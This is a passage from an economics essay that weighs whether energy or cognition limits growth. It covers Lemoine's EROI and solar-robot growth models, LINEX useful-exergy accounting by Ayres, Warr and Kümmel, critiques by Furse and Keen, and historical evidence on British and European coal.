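Lemoine adds that an economy may have to use the older sources first. Each new source needs a large initial investment, and an economy that ran on firewood might never have produced enough to fund the research behind solar cells. Coal was visible at the surface and easy to start using, so an economy running on coal could fund the move to oil, and one running on oil could fund the move to solar.

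### How much energy has to come back

Energy return on energy invested, or EROI, usually means the energy that a source delivers over its life divided by the energy used to obtain it. A source with an EROI of 10 uses a tenth of its output to replace itself and leaves 90% for everything else. An EROI of 5 leaves 80%, 2 leaves 50%, and 1 leaves nothing. Analysts call the steep drop at low values the "net energy cliff". Lemoine cites estimates of 5, 10 and 11 for the minimum EROI that a modern society needs.

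Lemoine's own definition applies to the whole economy at a given moment:

$$\text{EROI} = \frac{E_R + dE/dt}{E_R}$$

Here $E_R$ is the energy that goes into expanding or replacing the energy supply, and $dE/dt$ is the resulting increase in supply. If an economy invests a tenth of its energy and its energy supply grows by 1% a year, its EROI is 1 + 0.01/0.1 = 1.1. An economy can't invest all its energy because it needs some for other production, so EROI must exceed 1 plus the growth rate of the energy supply. If the energy supply only keeps pace with a population growing by 1% a year, EROI must exceed 1.01.

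This minimum is far below 5 or 10 because the usual definition of EROI adds up the energy delivered over decades, while Lemoine's counts only the increase in supply. Lemoine's EROI can therefore be negative when the energy supply is shrinking. It is also a poor warning sign of economic decline. In one simulation, an oil economy declines while its EROI is still above the minimum, and in another, a solar economy grows steadily while its EROI falls to about 1.05.

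The calibration mixes the two definitions. In an appendix, Lemoine (2025) uses engineering estimates of EROI, 7.75 for solar power and 10.65 for electricity from gas, as values of the new ratio. With energy growing by 1% a year, a ratio of 7.75 means that only 0.15% of the economy's energy goes into making panels. Under the usual definition, the share would be about 13%. The simulations in which output per person stays constant therefore assume that making solar panels takes much less energy than the engineering estimate implies.

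What decides the long-run outcome is the productivity of energy in making more energy. Lemoine writes it as $A_E Q_S$, where $A_E$ measures how productive energy is in making panels, and compares it with a threshold:

$$\chi = (\lambda + g_L)\left(\frac{\lambda + \rho}{\kappa_E(\lambda + g_L)}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Population grows at rate $g_L$, people discount the future at rate $\rho$, and $\kappa_E$ is the weight of energy in making panels. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs in the panel factory, not in the whole economy.

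If σ is below 1, output per person can hold steady only when $A_E Q_S$ exceeds χ. Below the threshold, panels don't yield enough energy to keep up with population, and output per person falls. This is Lemoine's version of the net energy cliff. If σ is exactly 1, output per person always settles at a constant level. If σ is above 1 and $A_E Q_S$ exceeds χ, energy gradually replaces all the labour and capital in panel-making, and energy per person grows indefinitely at the rate

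$$g_e = r - (\rho + \lambda)$$

where $r$ is the yearly energy output of the panels that one unit of energy can make. Its inverse, $1/r$, is the energy payback time, the number of years a panel takes to return the energy used to make it.

To simulate this growth, Lemoine sets σ to 2 and $A_E Q_S$ to twice the threshold, and finds that output per person grows by 0.2–0.3% a year. With the appendix's values, the formulas give an $r$ of 5.4% a year, so a panel takes about 18 years to repay its energy. The economy puts about 90% of its energy into making more panels, and energy per person grows by 3.4% a year. Output per person grows much more slowly because energy has a weight of only 0.05 in output, compared with 0.7 for labour.

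The choice of twice the threshold is arbitrary, so 0.2–0.3% is not a forecast for actual solar panels. An EROI of 7.75, by the usual definition, and a life of 30 years would mean a payback time of about four years. Put into the same formula, this gives growth in energy per person of about 24% a year, but output per person would still grow by only 1.6%. (A Lemoine draft from December 2025 keeps the theory and the 0.2–0.3% result, and adds a section on climate policy whose simulations are unfinished.)

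An elasticity above 1 is also hard to believe in this setting, because it means a factory could make panels from energy alone, with no machines or workers. Lemoine cites only one estimate for a related industry, an imprecise 0.42 for resource mining.

### When robots build the panels

Lemoine's other route to growth doesn't need easy substitution. Robots and energy make panels, and robots and energy also make more robots:

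$$\frac{dR}{dt} = A_E B_R^{\kappa_B} E_R^{\kappa_E} - \lambda R, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = A_B B_B^{\beta_B} E_B^{\beta_E} - \Psi B$$

$B$ is the stock of robots, which wear out at rate $\Psi$, and the subscripts mark the robots and energy used to make panels ($R$) and robots ($B$). In each equation the exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles production. Nothing in this loop is in fixed supply. Energy per person grows if $A_E Q_S$ exceeds a new threshold, which is lower when robots are easier to make or last longer.

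However fast this loop runs, its effect on the rest of the economy is limited because people still do the work in final production. Final production makes the goods that people consume and also the ordinary capital, such as buildings and other machines. Capital per person therefore grows at the same rate as output per person, $g_y$, while labour per person is constant:

$$g_y = \alpha_K g_y + \alpha_E g_e \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_y = \frac{\alpha_E}{\alpha_E + \alpha_L}\, g_e$$

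With weights of 0.05 for energy and 0.6 for labour, output per person grows at one thirteenth the rate of energy per person. If energy per person grew by an unprecedented 30% a year, output per person would grow by about 2.3%, close to the present American growth rate.

In this case human labour limits growth. Two extensions of the model, which Lemoine does not make, show how much the result would change if robots did more of the work. In the first, robots also build all the ordinary capital, so it too grows by 30% a year, but people still work in producing consumer goods. Consumption per person then grows by (0.35 + 0.05) × 30%, or 12% a year. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar economy without energy as an input.

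Now let robots replace people in final production too, so that $B$ takes the place of $L$ in the production function. Robots and energy both grow at $g_e$, and

$$g_y = \alpha_L g_e + \alpha_K g_y + \alpha_E g_e \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_y = g_e$$

Output grows exactly as fast as energy. If energy grows by 30% a year, so does output, whatever weight energy has.

| What robots do | Growth with energy weight 0.05 (capital 0.35, labour 0.60) | Growth with energy weight 0.50 (capital 0.20, labour 0.30) |
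|---|---|---|
| Make panels and robots | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Also make all other capital | 12% | 21% |
| Also replace people in final production | 30% | 30% |

The table assumes that energy per person grows by 30% a year and that technology stays constant. A large weight on energy greatly slowed growth when the energy supply was fixed, but here it speeds growth up because energy is the input that grows. Evidence that energy matters more than its cost share suggests would therefore mean that growth depends more on how fast the energy supply can expand. It would not by itself count against explosive growth.

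Lemoine's model also treats cognition as free, since its equations contain no compute and no instructions. Growiec and colleagues instead include instructions and treat energy as free. In a model that included both inputs, energy would have to power data centres as well as robots and factories, leaving less for making panels. If compute took a constant share of energy, growth would be slower, but the loop would still work.

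### Substitution, sites and materials

The assumption of Cobb–Douglas production matters most when people still do the final work. If energy per person grew by 30% a year for 20 years and output per person by 2.3%, each unit of output would use about 120 times as much energy. It is hard to imagine how a fixed number of workers would use so much. If the elasticity of substitution were below 1, growth in output per person would slow to zero as output reached a cap. When robots work only in the energy sector, Lemoine's finding that energy can fuel growth forever without new technology therefore depends on the elasticity.

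Under full automation, the result depends less on how easily one input can replace another. When robots, capital and energy all grow at the same rate, output grows at that rate too, however easy or hard substitution is. But the economy first has to adjust to much faster growth. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, as Lemoine assumes, an economy growing by 1% a year settles at a capital stock worth 4.2 years of output. At 30% a year, the same saving supports a stock worth only 0.7 years of output. Each unit of output would then use about a sixth as much ordinary capital, and more robots and energy would have to make up the difference. A Cobb–Douglas production function always allows this substitution. If buildings and machines are hard to replace with robots and energy, people would have to save much more, or growth would be slower.

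The loop also depends on constant returns in making panels and robots. If a fixed input, such as human inspectors, scarce land or a particular mineral, had even a small weight in their production, each doubling of robots and energy would produce slightly less than double the panels. Growth without new technology would slow over time, though the slowdown might take decades if the weight were only a few per cent.

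Lemoine treats good sites for solar panels as so plentiful that scarcity may not matter for a long time, but how long depends on the growth rate. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, a wider margin than the thousandfold one Erdil and Besiroglu estimated. Multiplying energy use by 5,000 would take 430 years at 2% a year, but only about 32 years at 30%. Panels also couldn't cover the whole planet. If they covered 1% of its surface and converted 20% of the sunlight into electricity, they would supply about ten times today's energy use, a level that energy use growing 30% a year would reach in under nine years.

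*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates how demand could reach the limits of Earth's energy resources. Demand grows by 2% a year without AI and by 15% with it, which shortens the doubling time from 35 years to about five. Slower growth delays the limits but doesn't change the shape of the curves. The paper suggests collecting solar energy in space as the next step. The simulation shows how quickly exponential growth uses up a fixed resource, but it can't show that AI would cause such growth, because the modellers set both growth rates as constants.

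Lemoine's equations also omit materials, although the paper acknowledges that panels contain mined minerals. Trammell and Korinek argue that rare-earth metals should not limit growth permanently, since they occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust and an economy with enough energy can extract them. On this view, a shortage of materials raises the energy needed to make each panel. In the earlier example with a four-year payback, doubling that energy would lengthen the payback to eight years and cut energy growth from about 24% a year to 11%. Storage and other equipment for a reliable solar supply would have a similar effect. Lemoine cites two analyses that put the EROI of a whole renewable energy system at around 5, which over 30 years means a payback of six years and growth of about 15%. Better panels would speed up growth, but the model leaves those out too.

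If an economy did run out of sites, its energy supply could grow only through better conversion of sunlight. The fixed-energy case would then apply again, where 1% annual progress in technology gives 20% growth if γ is 0.05 and 2% if γ is 0.5.

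## Does useful energy explain past growth better than capital and labour do?

An output elasticity of 0.05 for energy is its share of costs. Figures near 0.5 come from a small group of physicists and economists who estimate elasticities from the historical record instead of cost shares. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr, of the business school INSEAD, made the boldest claim, arguing that useful exergy, together with capital and labour, explains nearly all American growth up to the mid-1970s and leaves almost no Solow residual.

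### Counting useful exergy

Ayres and Warr (2002), in *Accounting for Growth*, sort each year's American fuel use by purpose, such as generating electricity, driving vehicles, or heating furnaces and homes. They multiply the fuel in each category by an estimate of that year's conversion efficiency and add up the results. For electricity they use the recorded kilowatt-hours. They also count draught animals, which turn about 4% of the energy in their feed into work, and ignore human muscle as negligible. They call the total "useful work", which is nearly the same as useful exergy.

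Suppose an economy burns 100 units of fuel in power stations at 10% efficiency and another 100 for heating at 5%. Its useful exergy is 10 + 5 = 15 units. If the power stations reach 30%, useful exergy rises to 35 units from the same fuel. Power stations in the United States improved by more than this during the twentieth century, as the fuel needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell by a factor of nine.

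Ayres, Brockway and Aramendia (2019) point out in *The Key Role of Energy in Economic Growth* that a boiler typically delivers more than 80% of its fuel's energy as heat but only about 5% of the fuel's exergy, or capacity to do work, because lukewarm heat can do very little. Heating a house therefore adds little to total useful exergy, however much its occupants would pay for the warmth.

### American growth from 1900 to 1998

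Ayres and Warr began with raw exergy, measured before conversion losses. In their data, American output grew faster than capital, labour or raw exergy. If doubling every input only doubles output, output can't grow faster than all its inputs, so no production function with that property could fit the data without a residual. Replacing raw exergy with useful work, which is what remains after conversion losses, avoids this problem, because rising efficiency made useful work grow even faster than output until about 1970.

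Their production function is called LINEX, for "linear-exponential":

$$Y = A\,U \exp\left(\frac{aL}{U} - \frac{b(U+L)}{K}\right)$$

Here $U$ is useful work, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital, and $A$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that they choose to fit the data. All the inputs are multiples of their level in a base year. The elasticities of capital, labour and useful work are

$$\varepsilon_K = \frac{b(U+L)}{K}, \qquad \varepsilon_L = \frac{aL}{U} - \frac{bL}{K}, \qquad \varepsilon_U = 1 - \frac{aL}{U} - \frac{bU}{K}$$

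The elasticities always add up to 1, but they change as the economy does. With $a$ = 0.4 and $b$ = 0.2, they are 0.4 for capital, 0.2 for labour and 0.4 for useful work in the base year. If capital and useful work then double while labour stays the same, labour's elasticity halves to 0.1 and useful work's rises to 0.6. So the formula itself makes labour matter less as workers get more machines and energy. According to Brockway and colleagues, mainstream economists reject the function partly because it need not show diminishing returns to each input.

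The function fitted badly with raw exergy, but using useful work instead cut its mean squared error from 34.5 to 0.9. Ayres and Warr found almost no unexplained growth before the mid-1970s. After that, output grew slightly faster than the function predicted, and the gap came to about 12% of growth over the last quarter of the century.

They suspect that information technology accounts for most of this 12%. Airline reservation systems, for example, let airlines fill more seats, which raises the value of a flight without much more physical work. If they are right, computers had begun to add output that useful exergy can't explain, and cheap cognition might do the same on a larger scale. But their equation has no measure of computing, so the 12% would also include the effects of anything else they left out. They accept that better capital or labour could explain it too. In one of their own examples,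 which has little to do with computers, American carmakers doubled their cars' fuel economy by 1989 after new standards in the 1970s, mainly through lower weight, better aerodynamics and better tyres.

Later estimates leave much more than 12% unexplained. Brockway and colleagues report that American useful exergy rose by only 53% between 1971 and 2010, or about 1.1% a year. GDP roughly tripled, or grew about 2.8% a year. Even with an elasticity of 0.7, useful exergy would account for only about 0.8 of those 2.8 percentage points.

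For the earlier period, adding raw exergy to the production function did not remove the residual, but adding useful work, which is fuel multiplied by efficiency, did. Efficiency rose because people designed better engines, turbines and furnaces, and Ayres and Warr attribute nearly all of what economists call technical progress to better energy conversion. Their accounting therefore moves much of invention out of the residual and into the energy input, and it would also credit energy with the gain from a better motor designed by AI. This makes it weak evidence for energy over cognition, since much of the thinking that raised American output seems to have gone into getting more work out of fuel.

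### Kümmel's machines

The physicist Reiner Kümmel introduced the LINEX function in 1982. In *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium* (2014), Kümmel and Lindenberger fit it to growth in Germany, Japan and the United States, using energy from national statistics instead of useful work.

The LINEX function is based on two limits on how an economy can combine its inputs. Machines can't run above full capacity, so giving them more energy than they were designed for adds no output and may break them. And at any given time, technology limits how much of the work machines can take over. In the function, labour's elasticity falls to zero when the economy is fully automated and has all the energy its machines need.

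They let $a$ and $b$ drift over time and attribute the drift to "creativity", meaning the ideas, inventions and value decisions that people contribute and that "cannot be made by any machine capable of learning".

| Economy | Capital | Labour | Energy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1960–2000 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.19 ± 0.20 |
| German industry, 1960–1999 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.12 ± 0.13 |
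| Japanese industry, 1965–1992 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.14 ± 0.19 |
| United States, 1960–1996 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.10 ± 0.17 |
| Typical cost share | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | none |

The elasticities are averages over each period, and those of capital, labour and energy add up to 1. Energy's elasticity is 7 to 15 times its cost share, while labour's is at most about a fifth of its cost share. The gap is smaller in West German services, which use less energy.

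*Energy, Entropy, Constraints, and Creativity in Economic Growth and Crises* (Kümmel and Lindenberger, 2020) reports newer results for German industry up to 2013. Energy's elasticity is 0.64 with LINEX and 0.53 with a Cobb–Douglas function, so it is high with both, though its exact size depends on which is used.

The evidence for creativity is much weaker. In every row of the table, the margin of error is at least as large as the estimate. Kümmel and Lindenberger infer creativity from changes in the fitted constants rather than measuring it independently, so in practice it works much like a small Solow residual. They count German reunification in 1990 as an instance of creativity because it resulted from a political decision. They also define creativity as something machines can't supply, so we can't use their estimates to predict what would happen if AI began to supply ideas.

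Cheap cognition can still matter under their limit on automation. They argue that machines and energy can replace more labour as information processors get smaller, for instance through the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. On this account, better information processing lets energy do work it couldn't do before, so the two inputs complement each other.

### Can an input be worth more than it costs?

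Elasticities equal cost shares only if firms are free to choose the most profitable combination of inputs. Kümmel, Ayres and their co-authors argue that physical limits stop them. Kümmel and Lindenberger add the limits to the firm's problem and get

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{X_i\,(p_i + s_i)}{\sum_j X_j\,(p_j + s_j)}$$

where $X_i$ is the quantity of input $i$, $p_i$ is its price, and $s_i$ is a "shadow price" that expresses the effect of the limits in money. Without limits, every $s_i$ is zero and the formula gives the cost share. To get the American elasticities in the table, with total costs unchanged, energy would need an effective price seven times its market price, capital about twice, and labour one fifth. Firms would want far more energy and far fewer workers than they have, but the limits would prevent the change.

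The obvious objection is that firms would have had to pass up large gains for decades. On the American estimates, a firm could spend 0.05% of its output on 1% more energy and produce 0.35% more. It could also dismiss a tenth of its workers, which would cut its costs by 7% and its output by only about 1.5%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even when firms don't fully minimise costs, their spending on research inputs reflects what they believe each input contributes, so cost shares remain informative.

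Kümmel and Lindenberger answer that a firm whose machines are already at capacity has no use for more energy, and that technology limits how many workers the firm can replace. But in a standard optimisation problem, a limit has a shadow price only when the firm reaches it, and they concede that firms usually stay below full capacity so that they can respond to changes in demand. They therefore add "soft constraints" such as union agreements and legal obligations to workers. These may well exist, but they are social and legal rather than physical, and nobody has shown that they are strong enough to make labour's effective price a fifth of the wage.

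They also plot the path of German industry on a "cost mountain", where downhill means cheaper production. Between 1960 and 1989, the industry mostly moved across the slope instead of down it. They calculated the slope using their own fitted elasticities, so the path is not independent evidence that something blocked the way down. If energy's true elasticity were close to its cost share, the mountain would have a different shape.

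Both sides could be partly right if each machine needs a fixed amount of electricity. *A note on thermodynamics of the production processes* (2026) treats the labour and energy that each unit of equipment needs as properties of the technology. Suppose a machine costs 80 a year, its electricity costs 20, and together they add 100 to output. Cutting off the electricity would reduce output by 100, five times what the electricity cost, but supplying another 20 of electricity without another machine would add nothing. Over a longer period, the firm could buy a second machine and the electricity to run it, and the extra output would only have to cover the cost of both. A sudden energy shortage would then have a large effect on output, even though the long-run elasticity of output with respect to energy would not be large.

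Ayres and Warr have another argument that doesn't depend on limits. An economy makes goods in stages, and they think later stages multiply the contribution of energy used early on, so that energy's effect on output exceeds its direct share of income. But Hulten's theorem implies that in an efficient economy, for small changes, total spending on energy relative to GDP already captures these knock-on effects.

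### Essential inputs can have small elasticities

The economist Steve Keen defends a high elasticity on the simpler grounds that neither labour nor capital can produce anything without energy. *Labour without energy is a corpse; capital without energy is a sculpture* (Keen, 2019) argues that economists are therefore wrong to treat energy as a separate input alongside the other two. *A Note on the Role of Energy in Production* (Keen, Ayres and Standish, 2019) builds a production function on this idea and concludes that the Solow residual measures exergy's contribution to growth. *Capital without Energy is a Sculpture…* (Keen, 2026) still calls rising energy use the fundamental cause of higher living standards since the Industrial Revolution.

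Keen compares the new function with one that uses cost shares. Energy has to fall by 80% to reduce output by 10% under cost shares, but by only 15% in the new function. These figures correspond to elasticities of about 0.07 and 0.65.

The higher figure follows from how the function is set up. In slides hosted by the research network Rebuilding Macroeconomics, Keen multiplies capital by the energy that machines use and labour by the energy that workers use. Giving every machine 1% more energy then has the same effect as adding 1% more machines. That could be true of an economy whose machines are short of power, but the function assumes it is always true.

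An essential input can have a small output elasticity. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is zero without energy, yet halving today's energy supply lowers output by less than 5% and raises energy's output elasticity only to about 0.10. A 90% cut lowers output by 31% and raises the output elasticity to 0.34. How much an extra unit of an essential input adds depends on how much of it the economy already has.

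Keen's slogan also applies to the other inputs. Keen accepts that energy alone produces nothing useful, and compares adding it alone to setting off a bomb in a factory. If being essential gave an input an elasticity close to 1, both capital and energy would have elasticities close to 1, but with constant returns the elasticities of all inputs must sum to 1.

### What a good fit proves

The energy-based functions track past output very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that output, capital and useful exergy all grow by 3% a year while labour grows by 1%. With constant returns, elasticities $\alpha$ for capital, $\beta$ for labour and $\gamma$ for useful exergy, and a residual of $r$ percentage points,

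$$3 = 3\alpha + \beta + 3\gamma + r, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 2\beta$$

If there is no residual, labour's elasticity must be zero, and any split between capital and useful exergy fits perfectly. A labour elasticity of 0.7 with a residual of 1.4 points fits just as well. We therefore can't tell from the trends whether technology improved or labour contributed nothing. Choosing elasticities to eliminate the residual will tend to push labour's elasticity towards zero.

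Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, makes this criticism using actual data. Furse fits world output to labour, capital and useful exergy with 49 annual observations and gets elasticities of 0.07, 0.24 and 0.68. These resemble energy economists' results, but Furse offers them as a warning. Capital and useful exergy have grown roughly in line with output, while labour has grown more slowly, so one could predict a low elasticity for labour before running the regression.

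Economies change slowly, so 40 or 50 years of data amount to far fewer independent observations, and short-term fluctuations add only a little information. Kümmel and Lindenberger use five coefficients just to describe how the LINEX constants changed in Germany. Ayres and Warr themselves cite an example of how little a close fit can mean. Bruce Hannon and John Joyce fitted several functions to American data for 1929–1969. With capital and energy as inputs, energy's elasticity was 0.98 and capital's was 0.03. With capital and electricity, capital's was 0.99 and electricity's was tiny. A function with only capital and labour fitted about as well, and every version explained more than 99% of the variation in output. Ayres and Warr conclude that econometrics alone can't identify the best production function.

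Ordinary production functions have the same problem. Output by definition equals wages plus payments to capital and profits, and simple algebra can turn this identity into something that looks like a production function, as Kevin Bryan explains in a note that Equitable Growth republished. A close fit may then reflect only the identity. Keen (2023), in *Putting Energy Back into Economics*, reports that one coefficient becomes negative when annual changes replace levels in Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas's original test. That is a reasonable test for energy-based functions too, but Ayres and Warr, and Kümmel and Lindenberger, judge theirs by how well they match the level of output. The case for an energy elasticity of 0.05 rests instead on the assumption that firms choose inputs well in competitive markets, which could also be wrong.

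Causation may also run from output to energy. A factory with fewer orders uses less electricity, and a regression that treats energy only as a cause will attribute the fall in output to the fall in energy use. Kümmel and Lindenberger accept that causation runs both ways. They say the German recession of 1965–67 and the global one of 2007–09 began mainly with falling demand, which then reduced energy use.

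Results also depend on how economists measure and combine the inputs. In *From Theory to Econometrics to Energy Policy*, Heun, Santos and colleagues (2017) fit functions with a constant elasticity of substitution to data for Portugal and the United Kingdom. Their results favour heavy investment in energy when they combine capital and labour first and then add energy, but not when they combine the inputs in a different order. In another comparison, simple measures of the inputs suggest investing about equally in labour and energy, while quality-adjusted measures put labour well ahead of energy, the opposite of Kümmel's ranking.

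The best statistical evidence for useful exergy comes from a later study of Portugal by João Santos and colleagues, which Brockway and colleagues describe. It uses cointegration, a method that checks whether trending series stay close to a stable long-run relationship or just happen to rise together. The researchers tried 32 combinations of inputs for 1960–2009. The only one that passed all their tests, including a test of whether the inputs caused the output, combined useful exergy with quality-adjusted capital and labour and had no residual.

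This is a much tougher test than a close fit, and it counts against the usual practice of leaving energy out. But it covers one small country over 50 years, and with 32 attempts, one could pass by luck. The result would be more convincing if the same combination passed in several other countries. Even then, it would show only that useful exergy belongs in the equation, not that its elasticity is ten times its cost share.

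### Efficiency gains in Britain

Marco Sakai and colleagues model the British economy with 27 equations estimated from data for 1971–2013 and 30 accounting identities, rather than relying on a single production function. In their model, MARCO-UK, cheaper useful exergy raises productivity, which encourages investment and raises output further.

Brockway and colleagues measure the effect of efficiency gains by rerunning their model with the efficiency of turning delivered energy into useful exergy held at its starting level. They report that these gains account for about a quarter of British growth since 1971, similar to the contribution of capital investment, while additional labour accounts for only 10%. They call the results provisional.

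A cost-share calculation gives a far smaller effect. Between 1971 and 2010, Britain's primary exergy rose by only 1%, but its useful exergy rose by 43%. Individual uses of energy became 58% more efficient, but a shift towards less efficient uses such as car travel limited the overall efficiency gain to about 42%. With an elasticity of 0.05, that gain would have raised output by less than 2%, while British GDP more than doubled.

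The one-quarter figure relies on an estimate of what would have happened without the efficiency gains, so it depends on whether the model's equations would still have held. One equation assumes that capital and useful exergy must be used together, which makes any loss of useful exergy reduce output more. The model also can't separate the effect of efficiency from that of the engineering behind it. If the estimate is right, it supports investing in better energy conversion, including research that AI might do, but it doesn't show that Britain would have grown faster by burning more fuel.

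### Keeping the data without the production function

Furse accepts the measurements of useful exergy but thinks Ayres and Warr undermined them by putting them into a production function. Standard production functions let an economy replace nearly all its energy with other inputs, which contradicts the physics that led Ayres and Warr to study exergy. These functions also require adding up very different machines by price and treating the total as a physical quantity. Furse prefers to assume that each technique needs its inputs in fixed proportions, which change only when technology changes.

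Furse's alternative is an identity that needs no elasticities:

$$\frac{\text{output}}{\text{worker}} = \frac{\text{final exergy}}{\text{worker}} \times \frac{\text{useful exergy}}{\text{final exergy}} \times \frac{\text{output}}{\text{useful exergy}}$$

Final exergy is what consumers buy, such as petrol or electricity. Worldwide, the amount per worker has hardly changed since the 1970s, so output per worker could grow only through better conversion of final exergy into useful exergy or through more output from each unit of useful exergy. The identity shows where the growth appeared but not what caused it.

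Across 101 countries, Furse finds that useful exergy per worker statistically accounts for more than 90% of the variation in output per worker, with both on a logarithmic scale. No country combines high output with low useful exergy. The six countries with the most output per unit of useful exergy in 2019, including Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland, are all tax havens, so part of their advantage may come from how GDP counts financial activity. The pattern fits the view that rich economies need a lot of useful exergy, but it could also arise because people buy more heating, cooling and travel as they get richer.

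Without a production function, the effects of AI are harder to forecast. Furse argues that nobody can know how even a 20% cut in primary energy would affect output, because so much else in the economy would change with it. An economy run mostly by machines would differ far more from anything in the historical data. If Furse is right, neither 0.05 nor 0.5 is a reliable guide to how such an economy would respond to an energy shortage.

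## Can history show whether energy causes growth?

For two centuries, energy use has risen along with population, machinery, schooling and scientific knowledge, so national totals can't show which of them drove growth. Other historical evidence is more useful. Geology determines where coal is found, so some places had cheap energy for reasons unrelated to the skills of their people. Long records may show whether energy use or output tends to change first. Some countries have also recently grown without using more energy, which is hard to explain if growth simply follows energy use.

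### Did Britain need its coal?

The historian E. A. Wrigley called pre-industrial England an "organic economy". Nearly all its energy came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for heating, so the supply of land limited how much it could produce. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) summarises Wrigley's estimates. Making 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. By 1800, English coal supplied as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland could have, about a third of the country. Wrigley thinks coal was necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient.

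Robert Allen argues that coal also played a role in invention. British coal was cheap and British wages were high, so replacing workers with machines was profitable even when the machines wasted a lot of fuel. Engineers then made the machines more efficient, until they were worth using in countries where coal cost more.

Joel Mokyr thinks knowledge drove the Industrial Revolution, and that without coal, inventors would have worked on replacing it. Ireland had to import its coal and paid 2 to 2.5 times the British price. But outside the metal industries, fuel made up at most 4% of costs, so Mokyr calculated that expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than 10%. Ireland's lower wages should have more than offset this increase.

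*Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, by Clark and Jacks, reports that annual output from the coalfields around Newcastle rose 12-fold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the real price of coal in London nearly halved. Either better mining technology had opened up deep coal, or plenty of coal had been accessible all along. Clark and Jacks look for evidence in the rents that mine operators paid landowners. If landowners in the 1740s had expected extraction costs to rise steeply, those with easily mined coal would have demanded high rents or waited for prices to rise. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents are about ten times what landowners actually charged. Mine owners who wanted to limit output even paid £300 a year to keep one colliery closed from 1734 to 1776.

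Clark and Jacks conclude that coal was already accessible before the Industrial Revolution, and that coal output grew because there were more customers with higher incomes, new ways of making iron, cheaper transport and lower taxes. If they are right, cheap coal underground did not start the boom, although it may have kept it going.

They also estimate what Britain would have lost without coal. Importing all its coal from a nearby country would have cost an extra 3.9% of English GDP. If Europe had had no coal, households could have burned imported wood, at an extra cost of at most 2% of GDP in the 1860s. Supplying industry with as much energy as before would have cost at least another 4%.

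These losses are small because energy was a small share of costs, and because the calculation assumes that foreign forests could have met the demand without much higher prices. Replacing only the coal that households burned would have taken 25 million acres of managed woodland, an area nearly as large as all of England's farmland. Households used about 35% of the coal, so replacing all the coal would have taken roughly 72 million acres, more than the area of Britain. Clark and Jacks accept that wood would probably have become more expensive, and call their conclusion about a Europe without coal "no more than an interesting suggestion".

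The sources of mechanical power in Britain help to explain why the two sides disagree. Fernihough and O'Rourke quote figures from Nicholas Crafts, in horsepower:

| Year | Steam | Water and other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 135,000 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 185,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 240,000 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 183,000 |

In 1800, steam provided only a fifth of the power. Steam engines then burned only about a tenth of England's coal, and most of the rest provided heat, according to Soft Machines' blog post *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. So Mokyr has a good case for the early decades. But total power rose 28-fold between 1830 and 1907, and almost all the increase came from steam. British iron production also rose, from 180,000 tonnes in 1800 to 2.5 million in 1850, according to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*. Charcoal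 could have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes, even if woodland had covered half of Britain.

The best evidence for Mokyr's view also comes from the early decades. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares the growth of English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skills were high, while closeness to coal explained little. The wage result is some evidence against Allen's view, although he was comparing countries, not English counties. The study ends when steam still provided less than half of Britain's mechanical power, so it can't show how much coal mattered later.

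### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke follow about 2,150 European cities from 1300 to 1900. They measure a city's economic success by its population, because nobody recorded city incomes over such a long period. They use a method called difference-in-differences to test whether cities near coalfields began to grow faster than more distant cities once coke-fired ironworks and steam engines had arrived. They allow for lasting differences between cities, for each country's growth in each period, and for features such as altitude, rivers and how well the land suits potatoes.

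People may have looked harder for coal near cities that were already growing. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also use each city's distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal. These rocks formed about 300 million years ago, so their location can't be a result of city growth.

Being near coal made no difference to a city's growth before 1750. An advantage appeared between 1750 and 1850, depending on the method, and later outside Britain. This is strong evidence that coal affected where growth happened. It is more convincing than a correlation between national energy use and GDP, because a city's growth couldn't have affected where the coal was.

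The paper also concludes that the new coal-using technologies explain about 60% of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900. This figure is much less reliable. If a mill owner moved a mill from a distant town to one beside a coalfield, the method would count the resulting difference in the towns' growth as an effect of coal, although Europe as a whole had gained nothing. The 60% also depends on an arbitrary benchmark. To remove the effect of coal, the formula in effect places every city 10,000 kilometres from the nearest coalfield. For a city 100 kilometres from coal, a benchmark of 1,000 kilometres would halve the estimated effect. The abstract of Fernihough and O'Rourke's 2021 published version reports that cities near coal grew substantially faster, but gives no percentage.

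Even a perfect estimate would not separate the effect of energy from that of knowledge. The coal was already there in 1300, and it began to matter when people learned to use it in new ways. The study measures the effect of new technology in places with cheap fuel, so both inputs contributed.

*Energy Transitions in the Long Run*, by Cherniwchan and Moreno-Cruz (2026), finds an earlier effect in English counties between 1086 and 1750, when people were replacing wood with coal. To separate cause from effect, it uses the Dissolution of the Monasteries, in which Henry VIII seized church land and so changed who could profit from coal. By 1750, the switch to coal had raised population density in the affected counties by about 28%. Extra energy therefore seems to have supported a larger population before the age of steam, though this does not show that people became richer.

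### Two hundred years of Swedish data

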